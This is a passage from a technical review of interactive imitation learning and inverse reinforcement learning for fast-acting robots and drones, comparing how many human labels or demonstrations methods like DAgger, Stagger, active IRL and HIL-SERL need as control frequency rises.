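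Kelly and colleagues suggest that perceived lag spoiled DAgger's later labels, but they did not measure the lag or check the labels against the driver's normal steering. The program also reached different states as its share of control grew, which could have contributed. The researchers repeated the comparison with a real car and simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road, while the DAgger policy collided once and left the road once. They caution that they had too little data from the real car to draw firm conclusions.

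HG-DAgger also depends on the driver's reaction time. Kelly and colleagues say it is unsuitable where the person cannot quickly recognise and respond to danger. A drone flying at 10 metres a second travels about 2 metres during a pilot's reaction time of 213 ms, so a pilot who sees it turn towards a tree 2 metres away cannot take over in time.

Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, provide more direct evidence about the labels. Ten students taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. Each student first steered the arm through 20 demonstrations. They then taught it in two ways, half of them in one order and half in the other:

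- They steered the arm through 40 more demonstrations.
- They watched half-speed videos of 40 attempts by the robot and used a mouse to show what it should have done. An overlay on the screen showed the size of the movement they were asking for.

Policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with about 40% for policies trained on the first 20 demonstrations and the labelled videos.

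Five of the students later steered the arm through five more demonstrations each and then tried to reproduce their own commands with the labelling tool. The correlation between the two sets of commands was 0.60 for rotating the arm and 0.22 for extending or retracting it, so the labels accounted for only about 5% of the variation in the original commands to extend or retract. Some of the mismatch may come from labelling with a mouse after steering with a game controller, but the labels were a poor record of how these people steered.

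The poor labels may not explain the whole gap between 40% and 60%. The robot's own attempts often took the arm into awkward positions where it needed to back out or change direction quickly, and those movements were harder for the policies to learn. But Laskey and colleagues also ran the comparison in small simulated mazes with a computer as the expert. Labelling the robot's own states then worked as well as demonstrations for a flexible policy and better for a simple one, so the human labels were probably part of the problem. Human labels can still be good enough for some tasks. The kart-racing program of Ross and colleagues learned to stay on the track from a person's labels at 5 Hz after demonstrations alone had failed.

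### What people do when they take over

Giving people full control does not guarantee good labels either, as *Q-OIL* showed. Its eight supervisors watched the simulated robot arm from two camera angles and could take over at any time with a hand-held controller. They controlled roughly 40,000 of the about 200,000 time steps recorded across 24 training runs.

To score these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task and used its estimates of how far the robot was from its goal. By this measure, the robot's latest action was about as good when people took over as when they left it alone. But in the steps leading up to a takeover, the robot had stopped making progress or moved further from its goal. People therefore take over in response to a stretch of behaviour, and a program that attributes the takeover to the last action before it will often pick the wrong action.

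Many of the corrections were no better than the robot's own action. After an average correcting action, the robot needed 3.2 times as many steps to finish the task as after the best available action, compared with 1.9 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the takeovers left the robot further from its goal than it was when the person took over.

These people could see the effect of every command they gave, so missing feedback cannot explain the poor corrections. They may have done badly because they had to start from whatever position the robot had got stuck in. The scoring may also be too harsh. The reference policy could do the task in a different way, such as gripping an object from the other side, and a correction that works would then score badly. Even so, a program that copies every correction as if it were the best action will copy many bad ones.

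*Q-OIL* instead treats corrections as hints about what to try, and adds a small bonus to the reward for actions taken during a takeover. This creates another problem of delayed credit. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a reward spreads back to the steps that led to it, so the bonus would also raise the value of the stalling that prompted the takeover. *Q-OIL* prevents this by calculating the value of future states from the task reward alone. In a simulated test, removing this safeguard lowered the success rate when the bonus was large.

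### Slowing down, replaying and simulating

All these difficulties arise because the machine acts faster than people can judge it, so one remedy is to slow it down, which works well in a simulator. If a simulated 100 Hz drone runs at one-eightieth of its normal speed, the person sees one step every 0.8 seconds while the simulated physics stays the same. A minute of flight then takes 80 minutes to watch.

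Real machines are harder to slow down. A robot arm that stacks blocks can usually move more slowly without changing the task much, but a walking robot falls at the same speed however slowly its controller acts. Knox and Stone note that taking fewer steps per second may be impossible in some tasks, such as helicopter flight. They warn that taking fewer steps can change the character of a task even in simulation. For example, a drone that has to hold each command for 0.8 seconds may crash before the next one, so a person who labels its commands is teaching a different task.

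Another remedy is to run the machine at full speed and have a person label a recording afterwards. Each label belongs to a particular frame, so there is no doubt about which step the person means, and the labeller can take as long as necessary. This works best when the answer is visible, such as whether the drone is above people or whether a robot has hit an obstacle. But the labeller still doesn't see what the suggested action would have done, and the students in Laskey and colleagues' study labelled poorly even though the video ran at half speed.

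Still images also leave out information that a controller needs. A single picture of a drone one metre above the ground doesn't show whether it is climbing or falling. Two successive frames can show this. In Warnell and colleagues' experiment, the program received the game's two latest frames for each decision.

Forces and torques (twisting forces) are a bigger problem because more frames may not reveal them. A gripper that holds an egg safely can look the same as one that is about to crush it. Two boxes can look identical even if one is four times as heavy and needs four times the force to accelerate at the same rate. Sensors can measure some of these forces, and the readings can be shown beside the picture, but someone who knows by feel how hard to grip an egg may not know the right number of newtons. If a controller's actions are motor torques, a person may be unable to name the right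 torque however much time they have.

A simulator can solve several of these problems. It can pause, show the forces it has calculated, try the action the person suggests, then return to the same state so the person can try another. This restores much of the feedback people lose when they label a recording. However, a person steering a simulated robot at normal speed reacts no faster than with a real one, and the poor corrections in *Q-OIL* were collected in a simulator.

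The simulator also has to be accurate. If its friction or object weights are wrong, a label that is right for the simulated robot can be wrong for the real one. Some real-world tasks may have no suitable simulator, which Warnell and colleagues give as a reason to learn from live feedback instead.

If a good simulator exists, people may not need to judge the fast steps. A developer could use a reward formula to train a drone to balance, as the H1-2 humanoid's developers did for walking, and ask people only about things that are harder to put into a formula, such as how close the drone may fly to a crowd. People can judge that from a whole flight.

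## How much one label tells the learner, and how many it needs

A drone that holds a steering command for a hundredth of a second barely moves before the next command replaces it. A person asked whether that command was better than another may be close to guessing, because the outcomes differ so little. But if the person already knows the right command, the label is as good at 100 Hz as at 1 Hz. The number of labels a fast controller needs therefore depends heavily on whether people label more by comparing outcomes or by knowing the right command.

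### The value of one short step

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, worked out how an action's value depends on how long the machine holds it. They write V(s) for the total reward the machine can expect from state s if it follows its policy, and Q(s, a) for the total if it takes action a for one step and then follows its policy. The difference is the action's advantage. If a step lasts a time dt, the argument runs as follows. (It omits the discount on later rewards, which affects all actions equally.)

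1. The machine collects reward at a rate r(s, a), so it collects r(s, a)·dt during the step.
2. The state changes at a rate F(s, a), so the next state is about s + F(s, a)·dt.
3. If V changes smoothly between neighbouring states, the next state is worth about V(s) + V′(s)·F(s, a)·dt, where V′ is the slope of V.
4. Adding the reward to the value of the next state gives

Q(s, a) ≈ V(s) + [r(s, a) + V′(s)·F(s, a)]·dt

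The choice of action affects only the part in square brackets, which is multiplied by dt, so the advantage of one action over another shrinks in proportion to dt.

Computers have this problem too. Tallec and colleagues tested two standard methods that estimate Q and use it to choose actions, and both performed badly when the time steps were small. If the error in the estimate is much larger than dt, the program is likely to rank the actions wrongly. Their own method learns the advantage divided by dt, which doesn't vanish as the steps get shorter.

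A noisily rational person picks the better of two actions with probability

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·A·dt))

where A is the advantage per second and β is the person's reliability. The table uses β = 1 and an advantage of 2 points per second. It measures information in bits, where one bit settles a question with even odds. The last column gives the number of independent answers after which a majority vote is right 95% of the time.

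| Step length | Chance of picking the better action | Information in one answer | Answers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 88% | 0.47 bits | 3 |
| 0.1 seconds | 55% | 0.0072 bits | 270 |
| 0.01 seconds | 50.5% | 0.00007 bits | 27,000 |
| 0.001 seconds | 50.05% | 0.0000007 bits | 2.7 million |

For short steps, the probability that an answer favors the better action exceeds one half by about β·A·dt/4. Finding the better action is like finding which way a coin is biased, and halving the bias quadruples the number of tosses needed. The information in one answer therefore shrinks in proportion to dt². An answer about a 0.01-second step contains about 6,600 times less information than an answer about a one-second step. At 0.8 seconds each, 27,000 answers take six hours.

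Labelling every step doesn't make up for how little information each label carries. A hundred answers about 0.01-second steps contain about 0.007 bits in total, compared with 0.47 bits for one answer about a full second. A person who labels every step at 100 Hz does 100 times the work of someone labelling at 1 Hz, but the program learns about 1/66 as much from each second of operation.

Interactive IRL can use these weak answers more efficiently because answers from every street with people in it help estimate the same reward weight on flying over people. The learner can then need 27,000 answers in total for that weight, rather than 27,000 for each state.

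The table's numbers come from the stated model, not from measurements of people. If a person's β were 10, the learner would need only about 270 answers at 100 Hz, although the number would still grow with the square of the frequency. The model also assumes that people judge each step by how much it matters, but a driver who sees a red light knows that braking is right, even though braking a hundredth of a second later would make almost no difference.

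The model doesn't fit people who are steering if it is applied to every recorded step. It would imply that a pilot picks the better command only 50.5% of the time, 100 times a second, and so flies almost at random. Real pilots fly much better because they choose movements that last for many steps, and the computer divides each movement into many labels. The table therefore describes a person judging isolated steps. The same person could answer more reliably about longer stretches, which is one reason some systems ask people to compare clips instead of single frames.

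### Whether more steps require more demonstrations

The claim that millions of steps need millions of labels is much weaker if the labels are exact. DAgger's guarantee of about uHε, where u is the most loss that one wrong action can add before the expert recovers, assumes unlimited flights in each round. Ross and colleagues' guarantee for a fixed number of flights per round requires a number of rounds proportional to (uH)².

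Suppose a wrong command loses the drone at most 2 points for every second it lasts. At 10 Hz, u is 0.2 and a one-minute flight has 600 steps, so uH is 120. At 100 Hz, u is 0.02 and the flight has 6,000 steps, so uH is still 120. DAgger therefore needs no more rounds at the higher frequency, but it collects ten times as many labels because it collects one for every step of every flight.

Behaviour cloning, which is supervised copying of demonstrations, requests no labels during training. Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that a fast controller does not necessarily need a huge number of demonstrations, although behaviour cloning's worst case of H²ε mistakes suggests that it would.

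A simplified version of the argument uses a pilot who always gives the same command in the same state. The program starts with a million candidate policies, one of which is the pilot's, and discards any that disagrees with the pilot at any step of any demonstration. A candidate that would disagree at least once on 10% of flights has a 90% chance of surviving one demonstration, but only about a 1 in 20 million chance of surviving 160. The chance that any of the million candidates this bad survives all 160 is less than 5%.

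The surviving policy therefore probably disagrees with the pilot on fewer than 10% of flights. The same limit applies when the policy flies the drone itself, because it follows the pilot's path until their first disagreement. If a flight scores between 0 and 120 points, the policy scores at most 12 points less than the pilot on average.

This argument does not depend on the number of steps in a flight. The 160 one-minute flights contain 96,000 recorded labels at 10 Hz and 960,000 at 100 Hz, but they take the pilot 2 hours and 40 minutes either way.

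The theorem by Foster and colleagues also covers candidates that act partly at random, and has larger constants:

J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ 8R · log(2B/δ) / n

J is the expected total reward for one attempt, π_E is the expert's policy, and π̂ is the learned policy. R is the range of possible total rewards, B is the number of candidate policies, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the accepted probability that the guarantee fails. With the drone's figures, the guarantee requires 1,400 flights instead of 160, again at any control frequency.

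If the reward can be as much as one point per step, R grows with H, and so does the possible loss. For a faster controller on the same task, it makes more sense to fix the reward per second, so that R stays the same. The policy must also use one rule throughout the flight, because log B would grow with H if each time step had a separate rule.

Foster and colleagues tested the result on a simulated two-legged walker and the Atari game Beamrider, scaling the rewards so that longer attempts did not automatically have larger totals. With this scaling, longer attempts required no more demonstrations for the same performance. In a third task, closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences needed a more complicated policy and the losses grew. These tests varied the length of an attempt, not the control frequency.

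The experts were neural networks with the same architecture as the learner, so one of the learner's candidates could match the expert exactly. A human pilot may not match any candidate, and Foster and colleagues note that in that case an error term that grows with H can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch.

They also prove that, when counting whole attempts, there are problems where interaction with the expert can't improve on this guarantee. It can still help on others. In one of their examples, the expert's first move is very hard to imitate, but a bad first move is easy to correct with the second. Behaviour cloning has to learn the hard first move, while DAgger needs to learn only the correction.

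### One label from each attempt

Counting whole attempts hides the difference between labelling one step and labelling thousands. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, counted individual labels instead. Their method, Stagger, lets the current policy make a complete attempt, picks one of the states it visited at random, asks the expert for the right action there, and updates the policy before the next attempt. Their Theorem 3 gives

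J(π_E) − J(π̂) ≤ μH · [log B + 2 log(1/δ)] / N

N is the number of single-state labels. The recoverability parameter, μ, is the most reward that one wrong action can lose if the expert takes over afterward. It plays the same role as u in DAgger's guarantee. The other symbols have the same meaning as before.

The bound comes from counting mistakes. If the policy is wrong on a share e of the H steps in an attempt, it makes eH mistakes, and each reduces the total reward by at most μ. If the labels are exact, the guaranteed limit on e falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of labels, because each label counts against the candidates that disagree with it. At a higher control frequency, the same e means more mistakes per attempt, but each one loses less reward if the machine can recover.

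The next table applies the formula to the drone, with a million candidate policies, a 5% chance of failure, and an average loss of at most 12 points out of 120. The third column is for the case where a wrong command loses at most 2 points per second, so μ is proportional to dt. The last column is for the case where one wrong step can lose all 120 points.

| Control frequency | Steps per flight | Labels if mistakes are recoverable | Labels if one step can be fatal |
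|---|---|---|---|
| 10 Hz | 600 | 200 | 120,000 |
| 100 Hz | 6,000 | 200 | 1.2 million |
| 1,000 Hz | 60,000 | 200 | 12 million |

At 0.8 seconds a label, 200 labels take less than three minutes. In the fatal case, labelling takes 26 hours at 10 Hz and 264 hours at 100 Hz. The guarantee holds with this many labels, but fewer may be enough in practice.

The same bound applies to interactive IRL if each of the B candidate rewards has one best policy and the person always names the best action, with those B policies as the candidates. The bound limits how much reward the learner loses on the task, but the learner may still have the wrong reward for situations that the task never reaches.

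Li and Zhang also point out that when a person labels whole attempts, the program can't learn from any of the labels until the person has finished the attempt. This delay can multiply the number of labels required by as much as H. A program that updates after each label can request its next label for a better policy.

However, Stagger needs a full attempt for every label, so the drone would have to fly for 3 hours and 20 minutes to collect 200 labels. Li and Zhang treat these attempts as free, which is reasonable in a simulator but not if someone has to stand beside the machine.

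### Steps that cannot be undone

When a machine is only steering, a mistake in one very short step can usually be corrected. If a drone turns towards a distant tree for a hundredth of a second, the next command can turn it back. But a command to drop a parcel can't be undone, however brief it is, and neither can the last wrong command before a crash. In these cases V doesn't change smoothly, so the calculation by Tallec and colleagues doesn't apply.

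The formula sets μ from the worst action in any state, so a single dangerous state increases the number of labels for the whole task. The last column of the table therefore gives very cautious estimates for a machine that is rarely in danger.

Demonstrations can be a better choice for the dangerous part. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't depend on μ, so the 160 demonstrations would be enough even if one wrong step could be fatal. Li and Zhang compare the two sources by a ratio, C, the cost of a requested label divided by the cost of one recorded during a demonstration. Requested labels have the better guarantee if C is much smaller than R/μ.

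At 10 Hz, a pilot records a label every 0.1 seconds. A requested label takes 0.8 seconds, which is eight times as long, so C is 8. At 100 Hz, C is 80, which is also the load of labelling every step. If mistakes are recoverable, R/μ is 600 at 10 Hz and 6,000 at 100 Hz, so requested labels have the better guarantee at both frequencies. If one step can be fatal, R/μ is 1 and demonstrations have the better guarantee.

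Li and Zhang use an invented cliff problem to show the value of combining demonstrations with questions. The expert walks along the edge, where any wrong step is fatal, and sometimes moves onto a safe slope. A wrong step on the slope leads to a rest area, and a learner that doesn't know how to leave it stays there for the rest of the attempt. The expert never enters the rest area, so a program that only copies demonstrations never learns the way out. One that only asks questions keeps falling off the edge before it can explore the slope.

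The combined method, Warm-Stagger, uses demonstrations to learn the edge and a few requested labels to learn the way out of the rest area. In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, it learned much more efficiently than either method alone when it had 800 recorded labels from demonstrations. With only 200 labels, it still had to explore the edge first.

### Few labels for a thousand steps of control

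Li and Zhang also tested their methods on four simulated robots from a standard set of tasks called MuJoCo: an ant, a hopper, a walker and a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah. Each attempt could last up to 1,000 steps. In the comparison that included Warm-Stagger, they allowed 400 labels for the ant and the hopper and 1,200 for the other two.

Stagger often needed far fewer labels than behaviour cloning to reach the same performance. On several tasks it did at least as well with half as many labels, although the gains were smaller for the ant and the hopper. With a cost ratio of 2, the combined method performed best on all four tasks when it had a suitable number of demonstrations.

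Each requested label came from a separate attempt, so the walker's 1,200 labels were spread over up to 1.2 million steps, or about one label per thousand steps. This is good evidence that not every step needs a label. At 0.8 seconds each, 1,200 labels would take 16 minutes, while 1.2 million would take 267 hours.

These experiments are weaker evidence about human labour. The labels came from a trained neural network that gave an exact command for every joint, which a person usually can't do. The experiments used cost ratios of 1 and 2, and Li and Zhang suggest that the walker could still benefit at 3, well below the 8 to 80 in the drone example. Behaviour cloning also had little variety to learn from, because it received consecutive steps from the same demonstrations. For the ant and the hopper, 400 labels covered less than half of one full-length attempt.

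### Commands that can take any value

Li and Zhang's theorem and the simplified version of Foster and colleagues' argument both depend on exact matches with the expert. A policy can exactly match a choice between left and right, but a steering angle can take any value. If the pilot steers 12.3 degrees, a policy that steers 12.31 degrees counts as making a mistake.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which a program learns the expert's command to within about 1/n from n examples, yet its expected mismatch rate is still 100% if any difference counts as a mismatch. A guarantee that counts mismatches is useless in such a case. Rounding the commands to a fixed set of values makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can build up too.

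Their main theorem concerns stable machines, on which the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially. It assumes this both for the machine left alone and for the machine under the expert's control. Even so, there are problems in which any method that learns only from demonstrations and produces a simple policy can suffer an error of at least about

1.05^H × ε

up to a ceiling that depends on how smooth the policy is. ε is the error that learning can achieve in the states the expert visits, and a constant factor applies to the whole expression. The factor 1.05^H is about 130 after 100 steps and 17,000 after 200. A policy counts as simple if its commands change smoothly with the current state, ignore earlier states, and have the same random variation everywhere. The theorem also covers IRL, unless the program interacts further with the machine.

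The proof uses two possible machines that the learner can't distinguish using the demonstrations. The expert controls each one safely, but the policy that steadies one makes the other unstable. A program that closely imitates the expert will therefore destabilise one of them, and small errors will grow at every step. In a simulation of such a problem, doing nothing eventually produced smaller errors than any of the learned policies, because the machine settled down on its own.

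Raising a drone's control frequency from 10 to 100 Hz does not necessarily multiply its errors enormously. The theorem assumes that the growth per step stays fixed as the number of steps increases. If the drone's physics fixes the growth per second instead, errors grow less in each shorter step. The theorem also describes the worst case, and Foster and colleagues' simulated walker, which had continuous commands, did not get noticeably worse over longer attempts.

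More complicated policies can avoid the problem on stable machines. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that action chunking helps. The policy predicts a sequence of commands and carries them out without checking the state in between, so it doesn't react to its own small errors at every step. Many robots are stable in this sense because a fast built-in controller moves them to whatever position the policy requests.

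For machines that are unstable without constant correction, Simchowitz and colleagues prove that no method can rule out exponential growth in error from ordinary demonstrations alone, so the demonstrations have to change. Zhang and colleagues add small random disturbances to the expert's commands during some demonstrations, so that the recordings also show how the expert recovers. They prove that this can prevent exponential growth without repeatedly questioning the expert. On the simulated HalfCheetah, it worked about as well as interactive methods. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than interactive methods, partly because one of them, DAgger, can collect labels from poor attempts.

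Disturbed demonstrations could save a lot of labelling, since the person only has to steer. But the theory assumes that the expert's command depends only on the current state. A human pilot who feels that the drone isn't following some commands might overcorrect, as Kelly and colleagues suspect drivers do when they share control with a program. Disturbances also wouldn't reveal how the pilot wants the drone to behave around crowds if every flight is over empty ground.

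### Exact actions and noisy verdicts

The table shows what each result requires from the person and how the person's work changes when the same task runs at a higher control frequency.

| Result | What the person provides | Human work at a higher frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational model | Noisy verdicts on single steps | Grows with the square of the frequency |
| DAgger, by Ross and colleagues | The right action for every state on the machine's path | Grows in proportion to the frequency if mistakes are recoverable |
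| Behaviour cloning, by Foster and colleagues | Complete demonstrations with consistent, exact actions | Stays the same |
| Stagger, by Li and Zhang | The exact action for one state per attempt | Stays the same if mistakes are recoverable, and otherwise grows in proportion |
| Continuous commands, by Simchowitz and colleagues | Demonstrations with exact commands | Depends on how fast errors grow per second |

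Real people's labels fall somewhere between exact actions and near-random verdicts. Foster and colleagues also found that halving the guaranteed error can require four times as many demonstrations, instead of twice as many, when the expert doesn't always take the same action in the same state. Asking questions during training doesn't, in general, remove the need for these extra demonstrations.

The guarantees for copying are also relative to the person's performance, not that of the best possible policy. If a person's labels on single steps are right only 50.5% of the time, a program that copies them perfectly will control the drone just as badly. To do better, it has to combine many labels and work out which action the person slightly favours.

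The supervisors in *Q-OIL* chose a better action than the robot in 52% to 70% of cases. If a person judged the same choice repeatedly, with independent errors, a majority vote would need about 15 answers to be right 95% of the time if each answer were 70% accurate, and about 1,700 if each were 52% accurate. Repetition wouldn't correct a consistent error, such as always gripping an egg too hard, because every answer would contain it.

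## Asking only at some steps

Li and Zhang's Stagger method collects a label for one randomly chosen state per attempt. A program that tracks its uncertainty can choose better states, and so can a person who sees a robot going wrong. Both approaches can greatly reduce the number of labels, but they don't always save the person's time, because someone who has to watch for mistakes is also busy between labels.

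### Choosing the most informative question

An active IRL program keeps a probability for each candidate reward, such as rewards A and B in the drone example, and updates these probabilities after each answer. Before asking a question, the program estimates how much information about the reward each possible question would provide.

Suppose the program can choose where the drone starts, and the pilot then flies it to the pad. If a crowd stands between the start and the pad, the pilot can fly straight or take the detour. With β = 1 and even odds between A and B, that choice gives the program 0.30 bits on average. If the ground between them is empty, A and B predict the same flight, so the flight gives the program no information. The program therefore asks for a flight from a start where the crowd is in the way.

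The quantity it maximises is the expected information gain,

EIG(s) = E[log p(τ | r, s) − log p(τ | s)]

where s is the starting state, r is a reward drawn from the current probabilities, and τ is a demonstration that a person with that reward might give. The first term measures how likely the demonstration is if r is right, and the second how likely it is on average over all the rewards. The program estimates the difference by simulation.

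1. It draws a sample of rewards.
2. For each one, it works out how a noisily rational expert would act, and simulates demonstrations from s.
3. It compares each demonstration's probability under its own reward with the average over the whole sample.
4. It averages the results, repeats the process for other starting states, and asks for a demonstration from the best one.

Manuel Lopes and colleagues introduced active IRL in 2009 with a simpler rule. Their program asks about the state where its estimates of how often the expert would choose each action are least certain. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) gives an example where this rule wastes a question. In one state, the first action is worth either 5 or 7 points and the second is worth 1, so the first is certainly better. In another state, each action is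 worth 3 points with probability 0.9 and 2 points otherwise, so either could be better. The first state scores 1.0 under the rule and the second scores 0.86, so the program asks about the first. The answer would help the program predict the expert's mistakes but wouldn't change which action the program takes.

A later rule, from 2023, asks for whole demonstrations that pass through states where the expert's next action is hard to predict. Bajgar and colleagues showed that this can fail completely, using a small grid with a "jail" that nobody can leave. Every action in the jail is equally useless, so the expert picks at random and is always unpredictable there. The program asked for demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful.

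### Single states or whole demonstrations

Bajgar and colleagues argued in their earlier paper that when a machine acts many times a second, it is more natural for a person to drive for a while than to label unrelated snapshots. They tested this on two kinds of grid, using demonstrations from simulated experts. One had 6 × 6 cells and three kinds of terrain with unknown penalties. The other had 7 × 7 cells, each with its own random reward.

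A demonstration taught the program more than a label for one state. But the demonstrations averaged 8.8 steps, and that many separately chosen labels taught it more than one demonstration did. On the grid with three unknown penalties, a demonstration had only a small advantage over a single label, because a few states held nearly all the information.

The better choice therefore depends on how much human time each kind of answer takes. In ten seconds, a pilot can record 1,000 consecutive labels by flying at 100 Hz or give about 12 separate labels at 0.8 seconds each. Most of the 1,000 are nearly identical, so together they aren't 80 times as useful as the 12. They could even be less useful if the program chooses its 12 states well and the pilot can judge them from a picture.

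### A guarantee for imperfect experts

Earlier guarantees for active IRL assumed a perfect expert, who needs to be asked only once per state to reveal the best action. Bajgar and colleagues proved the first guarantee for a noisily rational expert, who makes mistakes as people do. They seek a policy that is probably approximately correct (PAC), which means that with probability at least 1 − δ, its expected total reward is within ε of the best possible.

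The PAC-EIG rule applies the information gain to the policy's possible mistakes instead of the reward. For each state and alternative action, the program estimates whether its current choice loses nothing, a little or a lot, and requests the demonstration it expects to be most informative about this. Once the program has established that a drone should avoid crowds, it doesn't need to ask exactly how bad it would be to fly over one.

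The proof shows that as long as no policy meets the PAC condition, some question must yield at least a certain minimum of information. The program's initial uncertainty is finite, so it must eventually run out of such questions. The expected number of questions is at most

4h · |A|² · (|A| − 1)³ · |S| / [δ · (1 − exp(−β(1 − γ)ε))²]

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions, γ is the discount on later rewards, and h is the initial uncertainty, which is at most log 3 · |S| · |A| · (|A| − 1).

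This guarantee is far too loose to plan with. For 100 states, five actions, β = 4, γ = 0.9, and ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is about 9 trillion questions. But in the experiment on a 10 × 10 grid with random rewards and β = 4, a version of the rule reached a PAC policy with ε and δ at 0.1 by the 50th question, which amounts to 40 seconds of answering at 0.8 seconds per answer.

That version gives more weight to states the policy visits often, which helped because each grid had only two possible starting cells. The unweighted rule did about as well as older ones. A 2018 rule, which queries the states where the current policy might lose the most, roughly matched the new ones on an 8 × 8 grid where the program could start anywhere.

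These grids are much simpler than fast physical control problems. A drone's position, velocity, tilt and rotation take 12 numbers to describe, and dividing each into only ten levels gives a trillion states. The program also needs a model of how the machine moves and how reliable the person is. It must compute the expert's behaviour under every sampled reward, which is quick on a grid. But if each of 100 sampled rewards required a new policy, and each policy took 15 minutes to train, like the fastest humanoid walker described earlier, the computer would need 25 hours to prepare one question.

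On a grid with only three unknown penalties, both new rules found the best policy within ten demonstrations in all 16 trials. A drone's reward may also have only a few unknown weights, such as the penalty for flying over people, and that number doesn't grow with the control frequency. Computing is therefore more likely than human time to limit active IRL on fast machines, although no person answered the questions in these experiments.

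### Demonstrating only the part that fails

A person can also tell the program how the task divides into parts. In *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018), the person marks subgoals, which are states that almost every good route passes through, such as the doorway between two rooms.

1. The person gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the subgoals.
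2. The program learns a reward from the demonstrations and tries to get from each subgoal to the next.
3. If it takes more than the minimum number of steps plus a set allowance, it counts as struggling, and the person demonstrates only that stretch.
4. The program adjusts the reward to fit the demonstrations and to steer away from its own failed attempts, then tries again.

If the drone can reach a gap between two buildings but can't get from there to the pad, the pilot demonstrates the last 20 seconds instead of the whole minute. Nobody has to watch the attempts, because the computer can count the steps.

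Pan and colleagues tested this on grids of 12 × 12, 16 × 16 and 32 × 32 cells, and on a simulated car-parking task with about 5,000 states. They report that the program needed only a fraction of the demonstration data that standard IRL did, but give no percentage. Asking for a full demonstration after each failure was less efficient. Randomly chosen subgoals worked on the smallest grid but not on the 16 × 16 one, so how well the person chooses them matters.

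The comparison may be unfair to standard IRL. All the methods trained for the same number of rounds, and the researchers suggest that standard IRL may have needed more because it had more data to learn from. People chose the subgoals, but a route-finding program produced the demonstrations, so the experiments didn't measure anyone's time. The same program could also find the minimum number of steps between any two states, which somebody would have to estimate for a real drone.

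### When the person decides to step in

Luo and colleagues trained robot arms with HIL-SERL, in which the person decides when to take over, as in HG-DAgger. HG-DAgger trains the robot to imitate the person's corrections, while in HIL-SERL the robot also learns by trial and error. HIL-SERL's reward is 1 when a learned classifier detects that the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations, so that the robot's own attempts don't outnumber them.

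Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with imitation learning that had the same number of demonstrations or corrections. HIL-SERL's success rate was about twice as high on average, and it finished the tasks 1.8 times as fast. The same amount of human input therefore produced better results when the robot could also practise. HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL are still standard baselines for real robots, for example in *ReF-HIL* (2026), which measures human intervention as well as success.

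*Res-HIL* reran HIL-SERL on a robot arm that acts at 7 Hz. HIL-SERL eventually succeeded in 84% to 100% of attempts at three insertion tasks, but never at either version of a task that required routing a cable and plugging it in. Res-HIL starts from a policy that copies 20 demonstrations and learns only corrections to it. When the person takes over, the program copies the person's action and deducts points from the last three actions before the takeover, deducting the most from the most recent. Res-HIL succeeded in 88% of attempts at the harder cable task and at least 96% at the other four tasks.

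By the end of training on the easiest task, the usual measure of human effort, the share of time under human control, was close to zero. But the operator still had to watch the robot, because they were supposed to step in whenever it was likely to fail or cause damage.

The next table includes this watching time and compares Res-HIL with a policy that only copies 100 demonstrations. Res-HIL uses only 20 demonstrations, so its time for each task is the full training time (20 minutes for the easiest task and 45 minutes for the others) plus a fifth of the time for 100 demonstrations.

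| Task | Human time, 100 demonstrations | Success | Human time, Res-HIL | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peg in hole, easy | 30 minutes | 84% | 26 minutes | 100% |
| Peg in hole, hard | 30 minutes | 60% | 51 minutes | 96% |
| Vent insertion | 45 minutes | 80% | 54 minutes | 100% |
| Cable, two cameras | 60 minutes | 80% | 57 minutes | 88% |
| Cable, three cameras | 60 minutes | 92% | 57 minutes | 100% |

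The interventions led to better policies on every task, but they didn't save much human time compared with recording 80 more demonstrations. On the hard peg task, they took 21 minutes longer.

### When the robot asks for help

If the robot decides when it needs help, the person can do something else in the meantime. But the robot then has to detect its own errors.

SafeDAgger, an early method of this kind, trains a second program to predict whether the robot can safely act alone. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) noted in *LazyDAgger* that every request interrupts the person's other work, and that handing control over and back takes time. LazyDAgger asks for help when it predicts a large difference between the robot's action and the person's, and then leaves the person in control for longer. It made an average of 60% fewer switches of control than SafeDAgger on three simulated tasks.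 When a real robot handled fabric, it made 60% fewer switches and the robot's success rate was 60% higher.

A difference between two actions doesn't always matter, however. A gripper can take many paths through empty air but must be precise when it grasps something. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, therefore ask for help in two situations:

- The state is novel. The program trains several policies on different samples of the person's data, and treats a state as novel if they disagree strongly about what to do there.
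- The state is risky. The program estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task from there, and asks if it is too low. This covers states that are familiar but unforgiving, such as when a robot holds a fork close to someone's mouth.

The person sets a budget, which is the share of time steps at which the robot may ask, and the program sets both thresholds to match. Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the person as

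B = C × (L + I)

where C is the number of times the person takes over, L is the time lost in switching to human control and back, and I is the average length of an intervention. Suppose each switch costs a pilot 5 seconds. Ten interventions of 2 seconds each take 70 seconds in total, while two interventions of 10 seconds each take 30 seconds, although both record 20 seconds of steering. Long interventions are therefore cheaper per label, and this doesn't depend on the control frequency.

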